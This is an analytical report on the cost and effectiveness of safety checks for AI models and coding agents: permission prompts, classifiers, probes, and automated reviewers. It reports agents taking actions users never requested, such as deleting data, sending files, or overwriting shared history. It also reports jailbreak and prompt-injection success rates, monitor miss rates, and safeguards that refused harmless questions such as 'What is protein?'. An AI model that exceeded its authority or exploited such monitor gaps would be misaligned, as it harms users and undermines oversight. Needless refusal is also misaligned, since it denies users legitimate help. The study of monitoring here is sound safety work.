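People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject, where a plan is an outline of intended work that Claude sometimes submits for approval. This suggests that users read some of what they are asked to approve. But people may reject a plan because they want something built differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

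### Does the result apply to real projects?

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as developers do at work. They could have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose and were there to finish a task, or more careful than usual because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

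Anthropic does not say whether the position of the planted command was random. If it was not, the decline over a session may instead have occurred because the testers who had already seen 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in a post announcing the product's new default setting. The post doesn't list the commands used, and the result depends heavily on them, because a classifier would score better on dangers it recognises easily. The post also doesn't report how many safe commands either side blocked during the experiment, so the comparison covers missed dangers but not false alarms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approval by people, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate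 claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

Records from real work show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These records also have weaknesses, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

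In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of the reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

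Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would have less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality directly. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

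Interviews and incident reports make fatigue more plausible. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

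This evidence supports Anthropic's claim that routine approval is weak protection. Human reviewers do much better in some other experiments, so 13.6% is not a general figure for them.

### What an approval costs and what it buys

The design of a prompt can change the time people take and the mistakes they make. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows.

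Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information about requests like this.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

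Every participant made 12 approval decisions, so a count of decisions does not show how the four designs differed in reviewers' time or in safety. The median time more than doubled between the first design and the third, and the share of unsafe requests approved fell by more than half between the first and the last. Time is not a reliable measure of protection either. The last design took less time than the full log, and participants approved fewer unsafe requests with it, although Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that the difference in unsafe approvals was due to chance.

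Reducing the number of prompts does not always save much time, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only the cases that a model referred to them. A third group began by setting rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

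| | Every action | Model refers cases | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time per overreaching action blocked | 34 s | 32 s | 46 s |

Letting users set their own rules cut the number of prompts by 39% compared with asking them to approve every action. Total time fell by only 9%, which could easily be due to chance. The rules also blocked fewer overreaching actions, so the human time per blocked action was about a third higher. Yan expects the time saved to grow over longer periods, because people set the rules only once.

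People who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Fatigue from too many prompts therefore cannot explain their weaker protection. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The comparison is not fully randomized, because the rules determined which actions people saw and Yan recruited some of the people who set their own rules separately.

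The group asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. But more than a third of the prompts Yan's participants saw contained a questionable action, described in plain language, and the participants had no coding to return to. Approvals in the two experiments are therefore not equivalent. A log records the same click whether the reviewer took eight seconds or forty, and whether or not they understood the request. It also doesn't record the strain of staying alert. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload had decreased, and the study recommends that managers count supervision as work.

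The value of an extra minute of review also depends on how common unsafe requests are. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best design took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description and stopped 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests. If we treat the medians as averages, each additional unsafe request stopped takes less than two extra minutes of human time when half of all requests are unsafe, but about 15 hours when only one in 1,000 is. The 15-hour estimate may be too low, because it assumes that reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests in a row stay as alert as volunteers who see twelve.

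## Production records of safety screening in chat services

Chat service operators use classifiers to screen messages. Anthropic has published unusually detailed cost figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for content that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

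*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version. One classifier screens the user's input, and another screens the answer as the model writes it and can stop generation at any token. Together they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The 23.7% overhead is an estimate from list prices. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, averaging 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced them as if classifiers running on Claude 3.5 Haiku were screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haiku then cost $0.80 per million input tokens, while Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The average exchange therefore cost about 6.7 cents to serve and 1.6 cents to check. Reading the user's input made up 97% of the cost of checking. On an exchange with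 1,000 tokens each way, the same classifiers would add only about 9%, because more of the serving cost would come from output, which Sonnet writes at $15 per million tokens and Haiku reads at $0.80.

The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The figure applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, which withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it, refused 44% of traffic.

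### From two classifiers to a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that greatly reduced the compute needed for screening. The table sets the compute used by the paper's own version of the two-classifier design at 100. The last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that paid testers found, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

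| System | Classifier cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The team first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own but not alongside the question. This increased the compute required by half, because a model the size of Haiku now had to read the answer as well, which a smaller model had done before.

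The next system was a cascade, in which a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one that cost about three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is $1/3+0.1=0.43$, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report that the whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, which had already made the larger classifier three times cheaper. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

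The small classifier accounted for 77% of the computation, so escalating fewer exchanges could save little more. The team therefore replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes many numbers, called activations, at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The served model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

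The probe scores the exchange continuously and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final verdict combines the two scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. The probe shouldn't decide alone, since it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

The cost of 3.5 in the table follows from these changes. Removing the small classifier cuts the cascade's cost by 77%, from 27.8 to 6.4. Reducing escalation from 10% to 5.5% lowers it to 3.5. These two reductions account for the full drop, so the probe's cost must be close to zero.

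A probe adds some fixed cost. It reads the activations of one model, so the operator has to train and test a new probe for each model it serves. Testing probably costs more than training. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties and survey fees for the 2025 prototype and another $55,000 after a public demonstration, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the 2026 system.

The evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the original design's rate, testers would have been expected to find 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries. They found one, but they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none even at the old rate. Anthropic also changed the bounties, half the questions and the guarded model between tests.

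### Percentages of different things

Anthropic's announcements describe the savings with several figures that look inconsistent because each has a different denominator.

| Figure | What it compares | Model and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% more | 2025 classifiers with serving the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges |
| 50% more | Exchange classifier with the two older classifiers | Classifier costs only |
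| 40 times cheaper | Probe system with the exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5, production traffic in December 2025 |
| 100 times cheaper | A probe and classifier with the same classifier on everything | Test exchanges about weapons |
| About 1% more | Probe system with serving the model | Claude Opus 4, hypothetical |

The "40 times" figure compares the probe system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the series. The probe system uses about 29 times less compute than the older pair of classifiers.

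The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which gives it as the rough overhead if the system were applied to Opus 4 traffic. Multiplying 3.5% by the original 23.7% gives a similar figure, 0.8%, but the match may be a coincidence, because the 23.7% was a share of the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4's list price was five times Sonnet's.

Anthropic gives no percentage for Sonnet 4.5, the model the probe system was built to guard. If prices track computation, 1% of the cost of Opus 4 would be about 5% of the cost of Sonnet 4.5. A direct estimate from list prices is about 1.6%, assuming that Haiku 4.5 reads 5.5% of exchanges and that these are as long as those in the 2025 sample. The true figure could well be higher, because the escalated exchanges may be longer than average and the classifier may have to read parts of an answer more than once. Both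 estimates are far below 23.7%.

### Counting refusals

The 87% drop that Anthropic describes, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations in a small sample, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the system flagged during a month of traffic to Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's own comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two systems in between had even lower rates.

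The 0.05% is the share of queries that the system would have refused in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes these queries as harmless in its post, but the figure in the paper covers everything the system flagged, including any real attempts to get help with weapons. The false positive rate could therefore be lower than 0.05%, but not meaningfully higher.

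Moving from the cascade to the probe made checking cheaper but raised refusals from 360 to 500 per million queries. At the 2025 price of about 1.6 cents per exchange for the original classifiers, the move saves roughly $3,900 per million exchanges, or $28 for each extra refusal. It is worthwhile if a wrongly refused user loses less than $28, which seems likely for most questions. This assumes that the change in design caused the extra refusals, but the systems also guarded different models in different months, and the rates for the older systems come from their first week in production.

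### Probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has also published cost figures for probes, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Monitoring every request with a model as capable as the one being served could double the cost of the service, but they estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

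| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short harmful prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because real attacks are rare. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower overall error than every probe. Kramár and colleagues describe the probes as better than language models in a figure near the start of the paper, but they also call the performance "comparable", which fits the results better.

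A cascade, in which the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash, did better than either method alone. At one setting, the probe sent about 8% of cases to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of cases to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them if they are of average length, so the two figures may describe different settings, or the uncertain prompts may be shorter than average. The error bars are wide, so more data could change the ranking of the methods.

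Long inputs raise the fixed cost. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and the test set included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The team avoided most of this expense by designing probes that score a prompt by its most suspicious stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for one trained on long prompts.

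These findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. But the published costs come from comparing classifiers with each other on test data. They don't show the overhead as a share of the cost of serving Gemini, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 1% or 23.7%.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

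This percentage has a different denominator from the earlier ones, because the total includes the safety reasoning itself. If everything else went to serving the model, 16% of the total would be an overhead of $16/84=19\%$, close to the 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers. However, 16% is the top of a range, and OpenAI doesn't name the launches or define total compute. The share is also likely to be higher at launch than later, because OpenAI often begins with strict policies and a lot of computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice.

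For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content. OpenAI tunes the classifiers to miss as little as possible, since a false alarm leads only to a second check.

The main benefit of the extra computation is flexibility. OpenAI can change what Safety Reasoner looks for by editing the policy, whereas the operator of an ordinary classifier has to collect new examples and retrain it. Accuracy is a weaker argument for the method, because OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its open models that also reason directly from a policy.

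In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on an internal test and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The test counts an item as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 88% of the time would score about the same as Safety Reasoner, if its errors were independent. On two simpler public tests, an open model with 20 billion parameters came within 1.4 points of Safety Reasoner or slightly beat it. An operator with simple policies may therefore not need the more expensive model.

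### Blocking an answer or checking it later

A blocking check has to finish before the user sees the content. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner this way for images and for Sora 2, its video generator, checking the output in steps as the system produces it. In some other cases, Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously, so the user gets the answer at once and the check finishes later.

Checking later saves the user time but doesn't save computation, and it can use more, because the service generates a whole answer even for requests it should have refused. It also gives the operator time to recheck a flagged case before acting, so a false alarm doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

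The risk is that the user has already read the answer. The operator can end the conversation or close the account, but it can't take the information back. Let $D$ be the average cost of making a user wait for the check, $\pi$ the base rate, $m$ the false negative rate, and $L$ the harm that a bad answer does before a late check catches it. Ignoring false alarms, checking later is cheaper when

$$D>\pi\,(1-m)\,L.$$

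Suppose a safety check takes two seconds, the user's time is worth $20 an hour, one request in 100,000 is bad and the check catches 90% of the bad ones. Holding each reply until the check finishes costs 1.1 cents per request in the user's time, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from catching a bad request after the reply is sent exceeds about $1,200. This favours checking after the reply for mild insults and before it for instructions on making weapons. If a cascade sends only 5.5% of requests to the slow check, the threshold falls to about $70.

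Some checks cause almost no delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a small classifier can read the user's input while the main model processes it, so the check need not delay the first word of the answer. A probe can score the answer as the model writes it, while a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

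Scoring an answer as it appears is a compromise between blocking and checking later, since the user sees the beginning before the classifier has processed the end. Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 attempts to get forbidden information, and in 117 of them (1.17%) the classifier stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared. During the 2025 tests, a software error also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

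### Company figures and outside tests

All of these overhead figures come from the companies that run the systems, and those companies have an interest in making the overhead of safety look small. Outsiders can't check the figures because computing costs are commercial secrets. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the true costs of their methods for this reason and used illustrative figures, such as 0.1% for a probe.

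Production records have the major advantage of coming from real traffic. The cost of a check depends on how long conversations are, how often they touch on sensitive subjects and how rare harmful ones are, and a benchmark can't reproduce all of that. But traffic mostly reveals false alarms, not misses. Refusals are the only part of the cost that outsiders can measure.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse in several fields, including cybersecurity and biology. When a safeguard triggers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This may be far more often than the 0.05% of queries reported five months earlier, because the average session would need about 100 queries for a rate of 0.05% per query to affect 5% of sessions.

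A journalist at Understanding AI triggered the switch just by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers (Fortune, 2026).

Benchmark results give a better idea of how much performance users lose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when they counted refusals as failures. This drop reflects the loss for a user who gets no answer, on a test full of subjects that the safeguards cover. The loss can be much smaller when the weaker model answers instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, the pass rate on diverted tasks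 was 17.6%, and the overall pass rate was 22.0%. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most of the earlier switches had therefore been false alarms, unless the update also let more dangerous requests through. The safeguards remained a major obstacle for professional biologists, since Anthropic continued to advise against using Fable 5 for biology research or drug development. Claude Opus 5 also screens every request with a probe and sends what it flags to a second model, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that its cybersecurity safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's. The cost of running a probe is therefore a poor guide to how many users it will turn away, which depends much more on the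 forbidden subjects and the threshold.

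## Production records of review for coding agents

A coding agent may read files, edit them and run commands hundreds of times in one task, and some of those actions can delete data or publish secrets. Its operator has to decide which actions to check and whether to check them before or after the agent acts. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from their own systems, and the network company Cloudflare has published figures on its automated review of finished code.

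### Three tiers and two stages

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, but most actions never reach it. Anthropic describes three tiers. Actions that only read or search run immediately, and so do those that match narrow rules the user has set. Edits to files inside the project also run without the classifier, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

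The first stage of the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then writes a single token that means "block" or "allow". Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, a second stage reasons in writing and gives the verdict. The second stage's prompt differs only in the final instruction, so it can take almost the whole prompt from the cache.

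| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a miss. These rates imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions it saw and about 11% of the real dangerous ones. It was bound to add some misses. How many it adds in general is much less certain, because the rise from 6.6% to 17% represents only about five actions. (No whole number of misses in 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

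In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

The error rate can be much higher when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written to leave the target or the risk unclear. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). More than half of the actions in the test were unacceptable, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic, so these rates don't replace Anthropic's, but they do show that an operator can't assume a 17% miss rate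 for every kind of work.

Anthropic has also changed the classifier since publishing its rates. The published rates came from a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. In a two-week project with Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, and the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

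### What 1.085 calls leaves out

Every harmless action that reaches the classifier takes one call, and 8.5% take a second. The average is

$$1+0.085=1.085$$

calls per action. This makes the second stage look almost free, but the two calls are very different. Suppose the second stage writes 500 tokens of reasoning. The average harmless action then uses $1+0.085\times500=43.5$ generated tokens, and the second stage accounts for 98% of them.

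How much the second stage adds to the bill depends on caching. Suppose the prompt is 20,000 tokens long, cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary input price, and output costs five times the ordinary input price. If the first stage has to process the whole prompt, the second stage adds about 2% to the average cost of checking a harmless action. If the first stage can reuse 19,000 tokens from the previous check, the second stage adds about 13%, because the first call is much cheaper. Both figures ignore the surcharge for writing to the cache. The average number of calls per harmless action is 1.085 in both cases.

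Delay is also uneven. The median harmless action waits for one very short answer, but 8.5% also wait for written reasoning, so the 95th-percentile delay almost certainly includes that second wait. The average number of calls does not show this difference.

The average number of calls is an even poorer measure of safety. Without the second stage, the average would be exactly one call, with fewer misses but 21 times as many false alarms. A classifier that allowed everything would also average one call.

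The average covers only actions that reach the classifier, and Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 test actions included any that would normally skip it. If 30% of an agent's actions reached the classifier and the 8.5% rate applied to them, the average across all its actions would be about 0.33 calls per action.

Anthropic has not published how many tokens or seconds auto mode adds. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions only a possible "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay. Users can measure some of the overhead themselves, but this is becoming harder. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier. In many sessions, the server now reviews actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests, and Anthropic notes that these sessions have no separate classifier calls to count. A user's log of calls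 would then show no overhead from the checks, even though they still use computation.

### When a false alarm costs more than a retry

A false alarm in auto mode usually causes only one retry, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

Because of this limit, the false positive rate matters more than it would if each false alarm only caused a retry. At a rate of 0.4%, a session reaches 20 false alarms after about 5,000 harmless checked actions. At 8.5%, the rate of the first stage alone, it would reach 20 after about 235. Three false alarms in a row may happen sooner than they would by chance, because an agent often retries a blocked action with a similar one.

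Users can also turn the check off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and both stages together miss 17%, but with no check all of them get through. If using only the first stage led users to turn off checking for more than about 11% of dangerous actions, more of those actions would get through than with both stages. This is probably the best argument for the second stage, although nobody has published how many users would turn off a check that raised more false alarms.

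Counts of blocked sessions can make a classifier look much stricter than it is. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial. Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Claude Code denies an action when the server should review it but returns no verdict, so some denials have nothing to do with the classifier's judgment. Tests of the classifier's accuracy would leave these denials out, but an operator has to count them to measure the full burden of false alarms.

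### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access by default. The agent must ask for approval to do anything outside those limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

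| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. At eight seconds each, about the pace in Yan's experiment on permission prompts, answering them all would take 96 minutes, while answering three takes less than half a minute. Avoiding waits probably saves more time, since an agent that needs permission sits idle until the user comes back.

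The sandbox is the main reason there are only 0.072 reviews per action. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, recommends adjusting the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review. The 0.072 isn't comparable with auto mode's 1.085, which is the number of calls per checked action. A review may also take more than one call, because the reviewer can look things up before deciding, though it rarely does.

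Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, such as by weakening security or transferring data that the user had not meant to share. Its false negative rate was therefore 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode. These rates do not show which system is safer, because auto mode's rate comes from real actions that the company had caught.

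The false positive rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. If users were right to approve all of them, its false positive rate would be 0.9%, about twice that of auto mode. But people approve many prompts out of habit, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of these requests. Its approval rate is 99.93% when calculated over all actions, including those that never needed review.

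OpenAI says it monitors added latency in production, along with escalation rates and user overrides, but gives no figure for latency. It says only that Auto-review gives up some speed for security compared with letting the agent do anything. OpenAI's documentation separates timeouts from denials, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe. Separating the two is useful for accounting because a slow reviewer and a strict one need different remedies.

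The harm a check prevents also depends on the model it guards. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of 72 scenarios in which material that an agent reads is designed to misdirect it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the check prevented about 13 successes per 100 attempts. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded without safeguards and none with auto mode. Even a perfect classifier in auto mode could therefore have prevented less than one success per 1,000 attempts.

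### Ten calls at very different prices

Costs are easier to compare when approval systems are tested on the same tasks. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several systems on 682 programming tasks in which a careless agent could do harm. They also tested their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reviews the changes and decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, an inexpensive model.

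| Approval system | Checks per task | Cost of checks per task | Median delay | p95 delay | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | none | none | 19.7% |
| CARE, mostly fixed rules | 10.1 | under $0.0001 | under 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 10.5 | $0.0016 | 0.64 s | 1.33 s | 18.6% |
| Caper | 10.3 | $0.0135 | 3.22 s | 6.39 s | 6.7% |
| Auto mode | 6.2 | at most $0.0550 | not reported | not reported | 14.8% |

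CARE, gpt-oss-safeguard and Caper made almost the same number of checks per task. Caper cost more than eight times as much as gpt-oss-safeguard but let through far less harm. CARE also did better than gpt-oss-safeguard and cost almost nothing. The table excludes Caper's sandbox time, which is about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

Auto mode made the fewest checks but may have cost the most. In this test, its classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, not a Claude model, and cost at most $0.055 per task, ignoring caching. The agent cost $0.0035 per task, so the compute overhead, estimated from prices, could be as high as 1,570%. If the agent had cost 50 times as much and the checks the same, the overhead would be at most 31%. Overhead percentages measured on a cheap agent are therefore hard to apply to an expensive one.

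Wu and colleagues also ran Caper's approving model without the report on what the command had done. The number of calls and the median delay hardly changed. Adding the report raised the cost of the checks by about 11% but cut the 95th-percentile delay from 11.4 seconds to 6.4. In a separate test on pairs of harmful and harmless tasks that looked identical from the outside, the report reduced the share of harmless tasks blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. For this approver, the report's benefits far outweighed its added cost. The comparison comes from Caper's designers, and the tasks are much more dangerous than ordinary work, so the harm rates don't predict what an operator would see in production.

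### Reviewing finished code

Code review happens later, when an author submits a set of changes, called a pull request, to be merged into a project. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that, by October, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It also reviews every pull request inside OpenAI.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

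These shares suggest that people find the comments worthwhile, but they don't measure accuracy. An author can ignore a correct comment or make a needless change because of a wrong one. Checking a comment can also take a long time. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described repeatedly dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's work that Codex had been right.

Human time can become the largest cost. If the reviewer made one comment on 36% of 100,000 daily pull requests, and each comment took five minutes to check, people would spend 3,000 hours a day checking comments. The real total could be lower because authors often use Codex to deal with comments, or higher because some pull requests receive several.

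Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. They tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so tests on human code alone are a poor basis for setting the budget.

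This supports the idea that checking code can take less work than writing it, since one specific flaw is enough to reject a change. But the test can't measure what share of all bugs the reviewer finds, because it contains only bugs that reviewers had already found. Any new bugs the reviewer finds with a larger budget also don't count toward its score.

A reviewer that could access the whole project and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changes, but it was slower.

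### Why training and deployment need different graders

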